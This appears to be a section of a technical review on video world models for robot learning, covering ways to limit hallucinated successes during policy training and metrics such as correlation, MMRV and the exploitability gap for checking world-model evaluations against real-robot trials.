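Demonstrations rarely show the slips and missed grasps that a policy causes during training. Engineers can record more of these events, correct how the model responds to actions, reduce the reward for doubtful successes, or limit how much of the training depends on the model's predictions.

### Recording failures through unattended play

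In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) let a robot arm play with objects on a table. A vision-language model proposed a short task from the camera image, such as putting a carrot in a bowl, and the VLA pi-0.5 attempted it. Unusually worded tasks made the arm's behaviour more varied, which produced more slips, collisions and missed grasps. If an object came close to the edge of the workspace, the next task was to move it back. The system ran for up to eight hours at a time without supervision, including overnight.

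The arm played for 30 hours with three sets of objects: a bowl with a carrot and a toy bear, two blocks, and a towel. For comparison, people recorded six hours of demonstrations on the same set-up. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Ctrl-World on the different datasets and had each copy predict more than 500 clips from over 20 policies. People had sorted the clips by what happened in them. The table shows the LPIPS error (lower is better).

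| Event in the clip | Demonstrations, 6 hours | Robot play, 6 hours | Robot play, 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.084 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| Missed grasp | 0.080 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| Slide | 0.090 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
| Slip | 0.090 | 0.078 | 0.072 |
| Deformation | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Collision | 0.086 | 0.074 | 0.076 |

For missed grasps, the kind of data affected the model's error much more than the amount. With six hours of each kind, the error with play data was 18 percent lower on missed grasps and 13 to 14 percent lower on slides, slips and collisions, but about the same on successes. Using five times as much play data reduced the error by another 13 percent on successes, but by only 3 percent on missed grasps.

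The most common error in the model trained on demonstrations was hallucinated success. A model can predict demonstrations well by learning that a closing gripper lifts a nearby block, without learning that the fingers must be on either side of it. If a policy then closes the gripper a centimetre too far to the left, the model still predicts that the block will rise, and the policy receives a reward for a failed grasp.

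Yin and colleagues also tested whether the play model could predict policies' success rates. They trained 18 policies on demonstrations of varying number and quality, and ran each policy 20 times on the robot and 50 times in each world model. Success rates in the play model correlated with the real ones at 0.877, though with only 18 policies the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.95. A model trained on human play, in which an operator moved the objects freely, did worst and often produced blurry images. The researchers suspect that people's movements differed too much from the policies'. Varied data may therefore help only if it resembles what a policy would do.

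Finally, they used reinforcement learning in the play model to improve policies that had started from 5 to 10 demonstrations. They report that real-world success rates on two tasks rose by "up to 65%", but don't say whether this means percentage points. They describe the gain in one passage as an improvement over the starting policy, and in another as one over training in a baseline world model.

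The 65 percent figure seems to mean percentage points. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so 13 extra successes would be exactly 65 points, and no two scores out of 20 give a relative increase that rounds to 65 percent. If the figure is in points and describes one task, its standard error is at most 12 points, so the improvement on that task was large. However, the figure is the better of two results, not an average.

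Practice in the model trained on demonstrations helped less. Training became unstable as the policy exploited failures that the model predicted incorrectly, and success on the real robot fell. However, several policies that exploited a baseline model still worked well on the real robot. They had learned movements that made no sense in reality but earned high rewards in the model. Yin and colleagues suggest that these movements belonged to situations that arise only in the model. For example, a policy might learn what to do after a block jumps into the gripper. Real blocks don't do this, so the learned behavior would do no harm on the robot, and anything useful the policy learned elsewhere would remain. They give no success rates for these policies and found that long training could make policies worse on the robot.

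The play data took 30 hours of robot time, five times as much as the demonstrations, but needed only occasional human attention. Collecting it also required a policy that could already follow ordinary instructions, so a robot without one would need another way to start playing.

### Matching each outcome to its action

A world model can show the arm moving exactly as commanded but the object behaving as it would have after a different action. *A Case of Mistaken Identity* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this error. The test tries five actions from the same starting state in a physics simulator: the demonstrated action, holding still, reversing the gripper command, reversing the direction of movement along one axis, and moving half as far. The simulator computes the outcome of each action for comparison. The world model predicts all five outcomes from the same random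 noise, so any difference between its predictions comes from the actions.

For each of the four alternative actions $b$, let $\Delta_b$ be the true difference between its outcome and the demonstrated action's outcome, and let $\hat{\Delta}_b$ be the predicted difference. The test checks whether $\hat{\Delta}_b$ is more similar to $\Delta_b$ than to the true difference for any other alternative.

Prophet, a world model built for training VLAs, often failed this check. Its predicted differences were about the right size, but their average cosine similarity with the true ones was 0.17, or an angle of about 80 degrees. Changing the action and looking for any change in the prediction would easily detect a model that ignores actions, but it would miss Prophet's errors, because its predictions did change, often to the wrong outcome.

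Ordinary training does little to correct this. It adds noise to the true future video and teaches the network to remove it. When the noise is weak, the block's final position is still visible in the input, so the network can reproduce it without using the action. Zhou and colleagues instead ran Prophet's own generation process from pure noise and trained on the intermediate images, which don't contain the answer. The main term of their training loss penalises differences that point in the wrong direction:

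$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dir}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{b=1}^{4}\left(1-\cos(\hat{\Delta}_b,\, \Delta_b)\right)$$

The only part trained was a small add-on to the layers where actions enter the network, equal to 0.06 percent of the network's parameters. The add-on is active for the first four of six denoising passes, when the outcome takes shape, and off for the last two, which mainly settle how the image looks. Leaving it on for all six passes made the FVD video-quality score 62 percent worse, compared with only 2 percent when it was switched off after the fourth. At new moments in the ten simulated tasks used for this training, the model matched 71 percent of alternative actions to their own outcomes, up from 55 percent.

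The physical test used a small PiPER arm and a copy of Prophet fine-tuned on real demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues trained one policy in that model and another in the repaired version, with the same starting policy, reward and training budget. They tested each policy 50 times in each of four scenes. The trials used the same randomly chosen object positions for both policies, in random order, and the operator who recorded the results didn't know which policy was running.

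The pooled success rate was 46.0 percent with the original model and 76.5 percent with the repaired one, a difference of more than six standard errors. The repaired model gave better results in every scene. Success rose most, from 14 to 62 percent, in a scene where the robot had to put a cup in a bowl and a banana beside it. It rose least, from 70 to 86 percent, when the robot had to put a pot on a stove.

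This is some of the strongest physical evidence for any of these remedies, because the blinded operator and matched positions rule out several common sources of bias. But the trials compare two particular policies, so they don't show how much the gain would vary if the researchers repeated the training. They also don't show whether practice in the original model had helped or harmed the starting policy.

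The repair took about 1.8 hours on one data-centre GPU and no robot time, but it required a simulator that could return to exactly the same moment and try another action, which a physical robot can do only roughly. Some models don't need the repair. A2World, which already matched most outcomes to the right actions, improved by less than half a percentage point.

### Reducing the reward for doubtful successes

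Researchers faced model exploitation well before they trained VLAs in video models. In 2020, the algorithm MOPO addressed it for policies learned from a fixed set of recordings by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - k\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ estimates the model's uncertainty about what action $a$ will do in state $s$, and $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. MOReL, from the same year, used a cutoff instead. It trained several models on the same data, and where their predictions disagreed too much, it ended the rollout with a large negative reward.

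If $u$ is never smaller than the model's real error and $k$ is large enough, the penalised score is a lower limit on the policy's real value:

$$J(\pi) \ge \hat{J}(\pi) - k\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t u(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

In the earlier example, a firm grip succeeds 80 percent of the time in reality and a loose grip 50 percent, but the model predicts 85 and 90 percent. If the total penalty is 5 points for the firm grip and 45 for the loose one, their scores become 80 and 45, and training favours the firm grip.

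The guarantee depends on $u$ being high wherever the model is wrong. Several models trained on the same successful demonstrations may all predict that a block will rise even when the robot misses it. Their predictions would then agree, and the false success would keep its full reward. If the penalty is too strong, the policy avoids unfamiliar actions even when they would work better.

*HaWMPO* applies a similar idea to video, but trains a separate network to recognise hallucinations. To create the training data, the researchers had the world model generate short clips from recorded actions and compared each clip with the real video. They combined measures of visual features, depth, motion and image quality into a score $H$, from 0 for a faithful clip to 1 for a badly wrong one. The network learns to predict $H$ without the real video, which doesn't exist for an imagined rollout. Training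 then reduces the reward $R$ for each eight-frame segment:

$$\hat{R} = (1-\alpha H)\,R$$

Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed, one with an $H$ of 0.1 and the other with an $H$ of 1. With $\alpha$ set to 0.3, their rewards become 0.97 and 0.70. If each rollout were a single segment, GRPO would give them advantages of +1.94 and +1.25, compared with +1.62 each without the penalty. The policy still learns from the hallucinated success, but less than from the plausible one. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 would remove the worst hallucination's reward, but would also reduce the reward for useful rollouts with minor visual errors.

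The detector worked well in a small test. People labelled 50 clips from the simulated benchmark LIBERO, 18 of them as hallucinated. Given one hallucinated clip and one that was not, the detector scored the hallucinated one higher 94 percent of the time. A measure of image quality alone did so only 31 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing, because the hallucinated clips in this sample tended to look better than the others.

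The effect on policies was smaller. A penalty with $\alpha$ at 0.3 raised the average success rate on three groups of LIBERO tasks from 60.9 to 63.7 percent. One group improved by 8 points, but another fell by 2.4. Raising $\alpha$ to 1 turned that loss into a gain of 2.2 points, but the other two groups did better at 0.3. Choosing $\alpha$ for a physical task could therefore take several training runs, each followed by trials on the real robot.

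On a G1 humanoid, the starting policy succeeded in 27 of 40 trials of putting a tissue in a box or headphones on a stand. WoVR, which trains in a world model without this penalty, raised that to 29, and *HaWMPO* raised it to 32. The three extra successes over WoVR are less than one standard error, so the real-robot evidence that the penalty helps is still weak.

### Starting rollouts from real images

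Jiang and colleagues designed WoVR to reduce hallucinations without scoring them. WoVR starts some imagined rollouts from real images recorded shortly before the point where the starting policy usually fails. The policy can then practise the difficult part without the world model having to predict the whole approach first. By the formula given earlier, an error of 0.01 per action can shift the predicted chance of success by up to 33 points over 40 actions, but by less than 10 points over 10 actions.

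On LIBERO's longest tasks, WoVR raised success from 13.8 to 35.8 percent. The earlier method WMPO had made no difference on these tasks. Both methods used 2,500 attempts in the benchmark, so that was enough data to learn from. The real-image starts explain only part of WoVR's advantage. In a test on two other groups of tasks, removing them lowered average success from 82.5 to 79.7 percent.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the method on two physical arms, with three tasks per arm and 30 trials per task. The table shows average success rates in percent.

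| Robot | Imitation only | WMPO | WoVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka | 51.1 | 64.5 | 80.0 |
| AgileX Piper | 15.5 | 18.9 | 28.9 |

WoVR's lead over WMPO is about 2.4 standard errors on the Franka and 1.6 on the Piper, whose position readings are noisier. WoVR also uses a different video model, so the comparison doesn't show how much starting from real images contributed. WoVR's world model needed 120 real rollouts per task on the Franka and 180 to 210 on the Piper. The Franka rollouts lasted up to 16 seconds each, which adds up to about half an hour of motion per task at most, plus the time to reset the scene.

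A policy that always practices a long task from the same starting point may get too little practice on some of the difficult parts. In an extension called WoVR+, Jiang and colleagues had a two-armed robot pack a phone in a box, which takes about 70 seconds and has four stages. The starting policy reached the last stage in only 7 of 20 real trials, so rollouts of the whole task would give it little practice there. Those rollouts also increasingly overestimated how often the policy completed the later stages. Starting rollouts of each stage from real images brought the predicted completion rates closer to the real ones.

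| Practice in the world model | Successes in 20 real trials |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Whole task, one reward at the end | 10 |
| Whole task, a reward for each stage | 11 |
| Starting at the last stage only | 10 |
| Starting at each stage as often as whole-task rollouts reach it | 4 |
| Starting at all four stages equally often | 15 |

Equal practice raised success from 30 to 75 percent, a gain of about three standard errors. Its lead over whole-task practice with stage rewards is only about 1.4 standard errors. Short rollouts can also do harm. The policy with four successes usually reached the last stage but completed it in only 4 of 18 attempts. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to too little practice on that stage, but whole-task rollouts divided practice similarly without such a collapse, so an unlucky training run may also have contributed.

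Short rollouts reduced the time per policy update from 121 to 28 minutes, but they required people to mark where each stage began and train a reward model for each stage. The broader WoVR+ method also raised average success on six other physical tasks from 39.2 to 55.8 percent, measured over 20 trials per task. Training the model took 120 real rollouts per task.

A short rollout that starts early in a task may end before any reward is possible. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts practice near the end of the task and gradually moves the starting points earlier. A network that estimates progress helps choose these points, but it doesn't supply the reward, because the policy could learn to exploit its errors. On LIBERO's long tasks, the method reached 71.2 percent success, compared with 64.4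 percent for an earlier method that also used short rollouts but generated images. The reinforcement learning ran on one consumer graphics card instead of four data-centre GPUs.

### Limiting the policy's changes and checking them on the robot

Several methods restrict how far the policy can move from its starting behaviour, where the world model is usually most accurate. *HaWMPO* adds a penalty for changing the policy's action probabilities. Yin and colleagues kept the original network fixed and trained only a small network to choose its random input, so every action remained one that the original could produce. Tang and colleagues also keep the VLA fixed, and train a small network that adds a correction $\Delta a$ to its action:

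$$\tilde{a} = \mathrm{clip}(a_{\text{VLA}} + \beta\,\Delta a)$$

The setting $\beta$ controls the size of the correction, and clipping keeps the result within the robot's range. A small correction can fix a grasp that is a centimetre off, but it probably can't make a robot that always grasps a box push it instead, even if pushing would work better.

The way a policy explores also affects the model's accuracy. Pi-0.5 outputs a sequence of target positions for the joints. If training adds separate random noise to each target, the arm jitters in a way rarely seen in recorded movements. For WoVR+, Jiang and colleagues added the same noise to every target in a sequence, so the arm follows a different but smooth path. After 50 updates, this gave success rates of 92 and 94 percent on two simulated tasks, compared with 74 and 86 percent for separate noise. Randomness in the world model itself may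 also be useful. Yin and colleagues found that varied predictions made policies better at handling unfamiliar starting positions, much as domain randomization does.

None of these restrictions guarantees that more training will help. In WoVR's tests on LIBERO, success in the world model sometimes kept rising while success in the benchmark lagged behind, so the world-model score can't show when to stop. Yin and colleagues recommend using real rollouts to decide. Testing five saved versions of a policy 20 times each takes 100 trials, or more than three hours at two minutes per trial including resets. Even then, a fall from 80 to 60 percent success between two versions would be only about 1.4 standard errors. Stopping early also gives up any improvement from further training.

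Researchers can correct the world model with new recordings after the policy's behaviour changes, as Guo and colleagues did between rounds of VLAW. The recordings should come from the improved policy, as WoVR's experiments on LIBERO show. When the world model was trained on 1,500 attempts by the starting policy, the average success rate on two groups of tasks was 75.8 percent. Adding 1,000 attempts by the same policy raised it to 77.5 percent, while adding 1,000 attempts by the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5 percent.

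Jiang and colleagues skipped this step in WoVR's physical tests to save effort. Instead, they recorded several versions of the imitation policy beforehand. In Sharma and colleagues' drawer task, new recordings worked no better than extra practice from the test image.

The 1,000 new attempts in LIBERO were split across ten tasks, with 100 attempts each. On the physical Franka, 100 attempts would take up to 27 minutes of motion, plus resets. Engineers could use the attempts both to update the model and to measure the current policy's success rate on each task, with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. The success rates would help them decide whether to continue training.

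## Measuring a world model by how well its results hold on the real robot

Engineers can check a world model by running several policies both in the model and on the real robot, then comparing the success rates. If the two sets of rates agree, engineers can use the model to screen new policies and test only the most promising ones on the robot. But the same model can score well on one common measure of agreement and poorly on another.

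### Gap, correlation and ranking error

Suppose policy $i$ succeeds at a rate of $R_i$ on the robot and $S_i$ in the model. The average gap over $n$ policies is

$$\bar{G} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| S_i - R_i \right|$$

Without the absolute value, the same sum gives the bias, which is positive if the model overrates the policies on average.

Pearson's correlation measures how close the pairs of rates lie to a straight line. With $\bar{S}$ and $\bar{R}$ as the average rates, it is

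$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i-\bar{S})(R_i-\bar{R})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar{S})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar{R})^2}}$$

A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and −1 means they lie exactly on a falling one. Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks, so only their order matters.

The physics simulator SIMPLER, which Sharma and colleagues used as a training environment, was originally a tool for testing policies. Its developers compared its results with physical trials and introduced another measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

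$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j}\; \left| R_i - R_j \right| \cdot \mathbf{1}\!\left[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\right]$$

For each policy, the formula takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator wrongly ranked above or below it. The MMRV is the average of these differences over all policies. Swapping two policies therefore adds more to the MMRV when their real success rates are further apart.

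For example, three policies might succeed 20, 50 and 80 percent of the time on the robot and 50, 65 and 80 percent in the model. Both correlations are 1 and the MMRV is 0, because each simulated rate is 40 points plus half the real rate. Yet the simulated rates are too high by 15 points on average, and by 30 for the weakest policy. Improvements are also half as large in the model, so a 10-point gain on the robot is only 5 points in the model.

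A world model can also have a small average gap but rank the policies in the wrong order. If the real rates are 50, 52 and 54 percent and the simulated ones are 54, 52 and 50, the average gap is only 2.7 points, but both correlations are −1. The MMRV is only 0.033 because choosing the wrong policy here lowers the real rate by at most 4 points.

MMRV can refer to different formulas. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, print a version that uses places in the ranking instead of success rates. It would give 1 for the last example instead of 0.033.

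### Tests against physical robots

The RoboArena benchmark collects physical trials of VLAs on a Franka arm across many tasks and places. Two groups have tried to reproduce its results inside a world model.

In *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*, Chen, Leavitt and colleagues (2026) at the video company Runway ran eight policies in a world model from the starting images of earlier RoboArena trials, producing 1,450 rollouts, or about 180 per policy. About ten people rated each rollout on how far the robot had got with its task, giving more than 16,000 ratings in all. The policies' average scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with their scores in the physical trials, and an MMRV of 0.033. The best and worst policies were the same in both rankings, but a few policies of similar quality in between changed places.

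With only eight policies, the correlation of 0.95 has an approximate 95 percent confidence interval of 0.74 to 0.99. Chen and colleagues describe their MMRV as the worst error between any two policies, but it is the average of each policy's worst error. Their figure of 0.033 must come from SIMPLER's formula, because averaging whole-number rank errors over eight policies would give a multiple of 0.125. If scores run from 0 to 1, an MMRV of 0.033 still allows the scores of one wrongly ordered pair to differ by as much as 0.13.

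*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human raters with GPT-4o. It also tested eight policies, probably many of the same ones, and generated 4,186 rollouts of 30 seconds each. The whole test took 100 GPU-hours. The results had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard (approximate interval 0.94 to 0.998) and a Spearman correlation of 0.970. Eight policies would give that Spearman value if, for example, the model swapped one neighbouring pair and scored another pair equally. The correlation rose with more rollouts.

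These are strong results for telling good policies from bad ones, but engineers often have to choose between policies that are almost equally good. Suppose a world model's estimates of success rates have a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the real success rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the correlation between estimated and real rates will be about 0.98. If the real rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation falls to 0.71, and at 2 points it falls to 0.37, even though the model is just as accurate. A correlation measured on one set of policies is therefore a poor guide to how well the model would rank another set.

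Google DeepMind's December 2025 study of its Veo video model used more closely related policies. It compared eight checkpoints of the company's Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks with a two-armed robot, using more than 1,600 physical trials. According to the survey by Yu and colleagues, the study used Pearson's correlation and MMRV, and also ranked policies in conditions outside the training data. It also searched for unsafe behaviour in generated scenes, which doesn't require ranking policies. Chen and colleagues report that Veo's robot rollouts are limited to eight seconds, compared with 30 for their own model.

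WorldGym's protocol is a harder test than comparing average scores. It runs three policies (RT-1-X, Octo and OpenVLA) on 17 tasks from the BridgeData V2 set-up, and a vision-language model judges each rollout. Researchers can then correlate simulated and real success over every combination of policy and task, so errors on individual tasks don't average out. Scardecchia and Yang (2026) used this protocol in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* and obtained correlations between 0.49 and 0.62. Their models could still be good at ranking policies by overall average, so these correlations don't show that the models are worse than Runway's.

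### Choosing checkpoints and matching single attempts

1X, which makes humanoid robots, uses a world model to choose between versions of its policies. The model generates video from a robot's proposed actions and predicts whether the attempt will succeed. After the model was trained on data from a task of moving objects between shelves, 63 percent of its predictions for that task were correct. Adding a much larger dataset from another task raised its accuracy to 71 percent.

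Such a model can still be useful, because errors on single attempts partly average out over many predictions. According to 1X, a model that is right 70 percent of the time can identify the better of two checkpoints with 90 percent reliability when their real success rates differ by 15 points. If the model is wrong equally often about successes and failures, that difference shrinks to 6 points in its predictions, and detecting it with 90 percent reliability takes about 230 predictions per checkpoint. More predictions won't help if the model's errors favour one checkpoint, for example because that checkpoint makes a kind of mistake the model tends to miss.

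In its physical tests, 1X ran policies for ten minutes at a time on a task of dropping objects into a station. Neither the operators nor the schedule revealed which policy was running. Checkpoints that scored much higher in the world model generally did better on the robot too, although by different margins. The world model also correctly ranked a larger image encoder higher. The physical score added points for attempts and subtracted three for each reset, so it is not a success rate. These tests can therefore check whether the world model puts policies in the right order, but not whether it predicts the size of the differences between them.

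Training on failures mattered here as it did in *PlayWorld*. Without them, the generated objects shifted into positions that made them easier to grasp. The failures had to come from the robot's own policies, because failures staged by operators followed obvious patterns and didn't help.

*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) compares the outcome of each generated rollout with that of a physical rollout from the same start. Its benchmark has 2,989 recorded trajectories across eight tasks, about half from human operators and half from several checkpoints of one policy. The study covers seven video world models and four ways of feeding in the robot's actions, plus entries from a public competition with more than 100 teams. The 324,000 rollouts it reports are short segments, equivalent to roughly 11,000 to 16,000 complete attempts of 20 to 30 segments each.

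Three people scored each rollout from 0 to 3. A rollout with the right outcome but flawed video earned 2, and one with the wrong outcome but good video earned 1. Ma and colleagues conclude that staying faithful to the actions over a long rollout matters more than short-term realism. The model they built on these findings did 14.9 percent better than strong baselines on their main measure of agreement.

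This comparison is stricter than ranking because opposite errors can't cancel, and it may be too strict when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a policy succeeds 80 percent of the time from a certain start. In a perfect model it would also succeed 80 percent of the time, but the simulated outcome would match the recorded one in only 68 percent of attempts. Repeating the physical trial from the same start would show how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

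Engineers can apply the same measures to a physics simulator. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulated benchmark of 44 tasks, with scenes and robots calibrated to real hardware. It reports a linear correlation of 0.84 between simulated and physical scores for a model trained only on real data. This figure covers one model, so it presumably compares scores across tasks. If so, it measures how well the simulator predicts which tasks are hard, while Runway's 0.95 measures how well a world model predicts which policies are good. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show whether learned models or physics engines make better tests.

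Runway compared its world model more directly with PolaRiS, a method that rebuilds real scenes with Gaussian splatting for use in a physics engine. On the policies tested in both, the correlation with real-robot results was 0.986 for the world model and 0.98 for PolaRiS, and both ranked every policy correctly. With so few policies, the difference of 0.006 is not meaningful, but the world model needed only starting images, while PolaRiS needed a scan and manual set-up of each scene.

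### Whether better video makes a more useful model

Video quality does not reliably predict how useful a world model is for robots, so comparing models requires running policies. *WorldArena* combined 16 measures of video quality into one score. Across 14 models, the score correlated at 0.825 with people's ratings of the videos. Its correlation with usefulness was 0.600 when the models generated training data for a policy, and 0.360 when they planned a robot's actions.

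The human ratings show that the score measures visual quality well. The other two correlations are much less certain. The tests of training data and planning covered only six models, so the 95 percent interval around the correlation of 0.360 runs from about −0.64 to 0.91. That is consistent with no relationship, but also with a strong one. The benchmark measured usefulness in RoboTwin, a physics simulator, so these results are not direct evidence about physical robots.

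The same limit applies to its test of policy ranking. The benchmark's researchers trained five versions of pi-0.5 on different amounts of data and ran each in two world models. Success rates in Ctrl-World correlated strongly with those in RoboTwin, while those in Cosmos-Predict 2.5 correlated less strongly. Both models consistently overestimated the policies' success rates, much like the model in the three-policy example.

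*World-in-World* also used only simulators, in four settings that ranged from recognising objects to manipulation. An agent used each world model to compare actions before choosing one. In manipulation, the best world model raised a strong agent's success rate from 44.5 to 46.5 percent, a difference of four episodes in 200. Gains were larger in navigation and recognition, which mostly require predicting a new view rather than contact between objects.

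The study found that controllability matters more than visual quality, but it measured controllability by the LPIPS error between the predicted images and what the agent actually saw after acting. This is a prediction score, like those in most papers on world models. The study compared it with scores for how attractive and sharp the images looked. The result therefore supports judging videos by how closely they match what really happened rather than by how good they look.

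*WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) added tests on a physical robot. Six models were tested as sources of training data and as planners on two tasks, pouring water and wiping a table, with ten trials per condition. The rank correlation between success in the RoboTwin simulator and success on the robot was 0.348, with a p-value of 0.499, so a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about half the time if the two were unrelated. CogVideoX, an open video generator, was among the weaker planners in simulation but wiped the real table in five of ten trials, more than any other model.

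It is easy to read too much into this weak association. Of the 24 physical conditions, 14 had no successes at all, and ten failures in ten trials are still consistent with a true success rate of 28 percent. The correlation's approximate interval is −0.65 to 0.90. The tasks also differed, since the RoboTwin tests involved adjusting a bottle and clicking a bell. A model that is good with bottles but bad at wiping would lower the correlation even if the simulator were perfect. Jin and colleagues treat the correlation as descriptive and recommend direct physical tests.

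They also measured how useful seven world models were by training policies in them with reinforcement learning. The starting policy clicked the bell in 44 percent of simulated trials and adjusted the bottle in 55 percent. After training, the best results were 75 percent for the bell, in WoVR's model, and 71 percent for the bottle, in Ctrl-World. Training directly in RoboTwin gave 87 percent for the bell and 79 percent for the bottle. These are the highest scores reached during training, so they are somewhat optimistic.

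Here, too, more accurate motion didn't guarantee better training. IRASim followed the arm's true path more closely than the action-controlled version of Cosmos-Predict 2.5, but when both used the same learned reward, policies trained in Cosmos did better on both tasks.

In a small physical pilot, each policy had ten trials at lifting a bottle with the arm. The starting policy got 10 percent of the way through the task on average, while policies trained in WoVR's model and in Ctrl-World got 25 and 30 percent, respectively. The scores include partial credit for reaching and grasping, so they don't show how often the robot lifted the bottle.

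### A test with predictable latents

Scardecchia and Yang ran a cleaner test of prediction scores by comparing world models that differed only in the encoder and decoder. Latents from an encoder trained only to reproduce images can describe a scene well but change in complicated ways from one frame to the next. They added a second training objective. One version trains the encoder so that a small network can predict the next latent from the current latent and the action. Another trains it so that an inverse dynamics model can recover the action from two successive latents.

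A latent that is easy to predict tends to lose visual detail. To compensate, they gave the decoder an earlier frame, which supplies the parts of the scene that stay the same. They then ran WorldGym's three policies on its 17 tasks in each world model, using either ten or two denoising steps per frame. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the rollouts. The table shows the image error on held-out video and the correlation with real success rates.

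| Encoder and decoder | LPIPS, 10 steps | Correlation, 10 steps | LPIPS, 2 steps | Correlation, 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no further training | 0.208 | 0.57 | 0.250 | 0.21 |
| Trained on reconstruction | 0.194 | 0.51 | 0.232 | 0.21 |
| Same, decoder sees earlier frame | 0.176 | 0.49 | 0.198 | 0.15 |
| Same, plus inverse dynamics | 0.160 | 0.57 | 0.162 | 0.51 |
| Same, plus latent prediction | 0.169 | 0.62 | 0.177 | 0.67 |

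At ten steps, the best model's image error is almost a quarter lower than the worst model's, but the models' correlations hardly differ. The correlations have standard errors of 0.07 to 0.10, and the original encoder, which has the highest image error, correlates as well as inverse dynamics. These results therefore don't establish that predictable latents are better for policy evaluation at ten steps.

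At two steps, the correlation falls to 0.21 or below for the models trained only to reconstruct images, but is still 0.67 for latent prediction. Two entries in the table have nearly the same image error, 0.194 and 0.198, but correlations of 0.51 and 0.15. So a model can lose most of its value for testing policies while its image error barely changes. Scardecchia and Yang ran this part of the study with one training seed per model, so the exact numbers might change with another seed.

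### What else changes the gap

The gap depends on the whole test, including the judge as well as the world model. Suppose a policy succeeds in 50 percent of real trials but in 60 percent of the world model's rollouts. If the judge accepts 70 percent of the successes and 20 percent of the failures, the measured success rate in the model will be $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.50$. The measured gap is then zero, although both the model and the judge are wrong, and a better judge would make it larger.

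A judge also has to account for the world model's errors. If the robot picks up the right object and the object then vanishes, a judge limited to yes or no will count this as the policy's failure. Jeon and colleagues have the judge look for such errors in the wrist camera's view and grade progress from 0 to 5 using the outside cameras, so the score includes what the policy achieved before the error. This makes the ranking of policies fairer, but it also keeps some of the world model's failures out of the score. A world model in which objects often vanish halfway through a task could still rank policies well by their early progress.

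The robot's controller is a third part, which turns the policy's commands into motor movements. A real arm may lag or stop short of its target. X Square Robot tuned the simulated controllers until the simulated arm's position matched the real arm's to within millimetres under the same commands. Without this step, a fault in the controller would look like a fault in the simulated physics. World models have a similar problem with policies that use different kinds of commands. RoboWorld's model takes gripper positions as input, so Jeon and colleagues added a small converter for policies that output joint speeds. Any error in the converter counts against those policies only.

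The gap also depends on the choice of tasks. If every policy succeeds 95 percent of the time, a model that always shows success has a gap of just 5 points. The same model would be useless on a task where policies often fail.

Even with the same judge, controller and tasks, the gap depends on the policy. If a model turns a share $h$ of real failures into successes and makes no other errors, its success rate is

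$$S = R + h(1-R)$$

With $h = 0.3$, the model overestimates a policy's success rate by 24 percentage points when the real rate is 20 percent, but by only 6 points when it is 80 percent. The estimated rate is still a linear function of the real rate, so the two are perfectly correlated across policies with this $h$. The correlation can therefore be high even when the model hallucinates often, as long as it does so about equally often for every policy.

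Researchers can separate some of these effects. If the same judge scores real and generated videos, its errors affect both sets of scores. If people also score a sample of the generated videos, the difference between their scores and the judge's shows how much of the gap comes from judging. Replaying recorded actions in the world model removes the policy's reactions, so any wrong outcome comes from the model or the way it receives commands.

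### From ranking policies to training them

If a world model ranks existing policies accurately, that is only weak evidence that it is safe to train in, because training can exploit errors that those policies rarely trigger. Such exploitation raises $h$ in the formula above for the trained policy. If $h$ rises from 0.3 to 0.8 while the real success rate stays at 50 percent, the success rate in the model rises from 65 to 90 percent.

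Yu and colleagues therefore argue that the evidence for a world model should match its intended use. They arrange the common measures in eight levels, from how realistic the video looks to whether the model improves a policy. The lower levels are enough for a model offered as a video generator, but anyone who offers one for training robots should state the tasks, policies, rollout length and purpose it is meant for, then test it for that use.

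For training, they recommend two numbers. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting policy and $\hat{\pi}$ the policy after training in the model. The lift is the real improvement, and the exploitability gap is the amount by which the model overrates the trained policy:

$$\text{Lift} = J(\hat{\pi}) - J(\pi_0), \qquad \text{XGap} = \hat{J}(\hat{\pi}) - J(\hat{\pi})$$

If training raises real success from 50 to 60 percent and the model's estimate from 55 to 90 percent, the lift is 10 points and the exploitability gap is 30. The policy has improved, but most of the estimated gain doesn't appear on the real robot. The gap was 5 points before training, so training added 25. Comparing the gap before and after training separates the model's initial overestimate from exploitation.

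Yu and colleagues surveyed about forty recent works on training, testing and data generation with world models. About a dozen measured how well the model ranked policies, but essentially none reported an exploitability gap. Ha and Schmidhuber had published the numbers needed to calculate one for their Doom experiment in 2018. Reporting the gap takes little extra work, since researchers who test a trained policy on a robot usually already have its score in the model.

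Their full proposal is harder to carry out. It includes trying different actions from the same starting state, testing policies unlike those that produced the training data, and searching for actions whose results the model predicts wrongly. For physical robots, they suggest a smaller version that uses a few repeated starting states and three to five policies of clearly different strength, and checks whether the rollouts the model rates highest also succeed on the robot.

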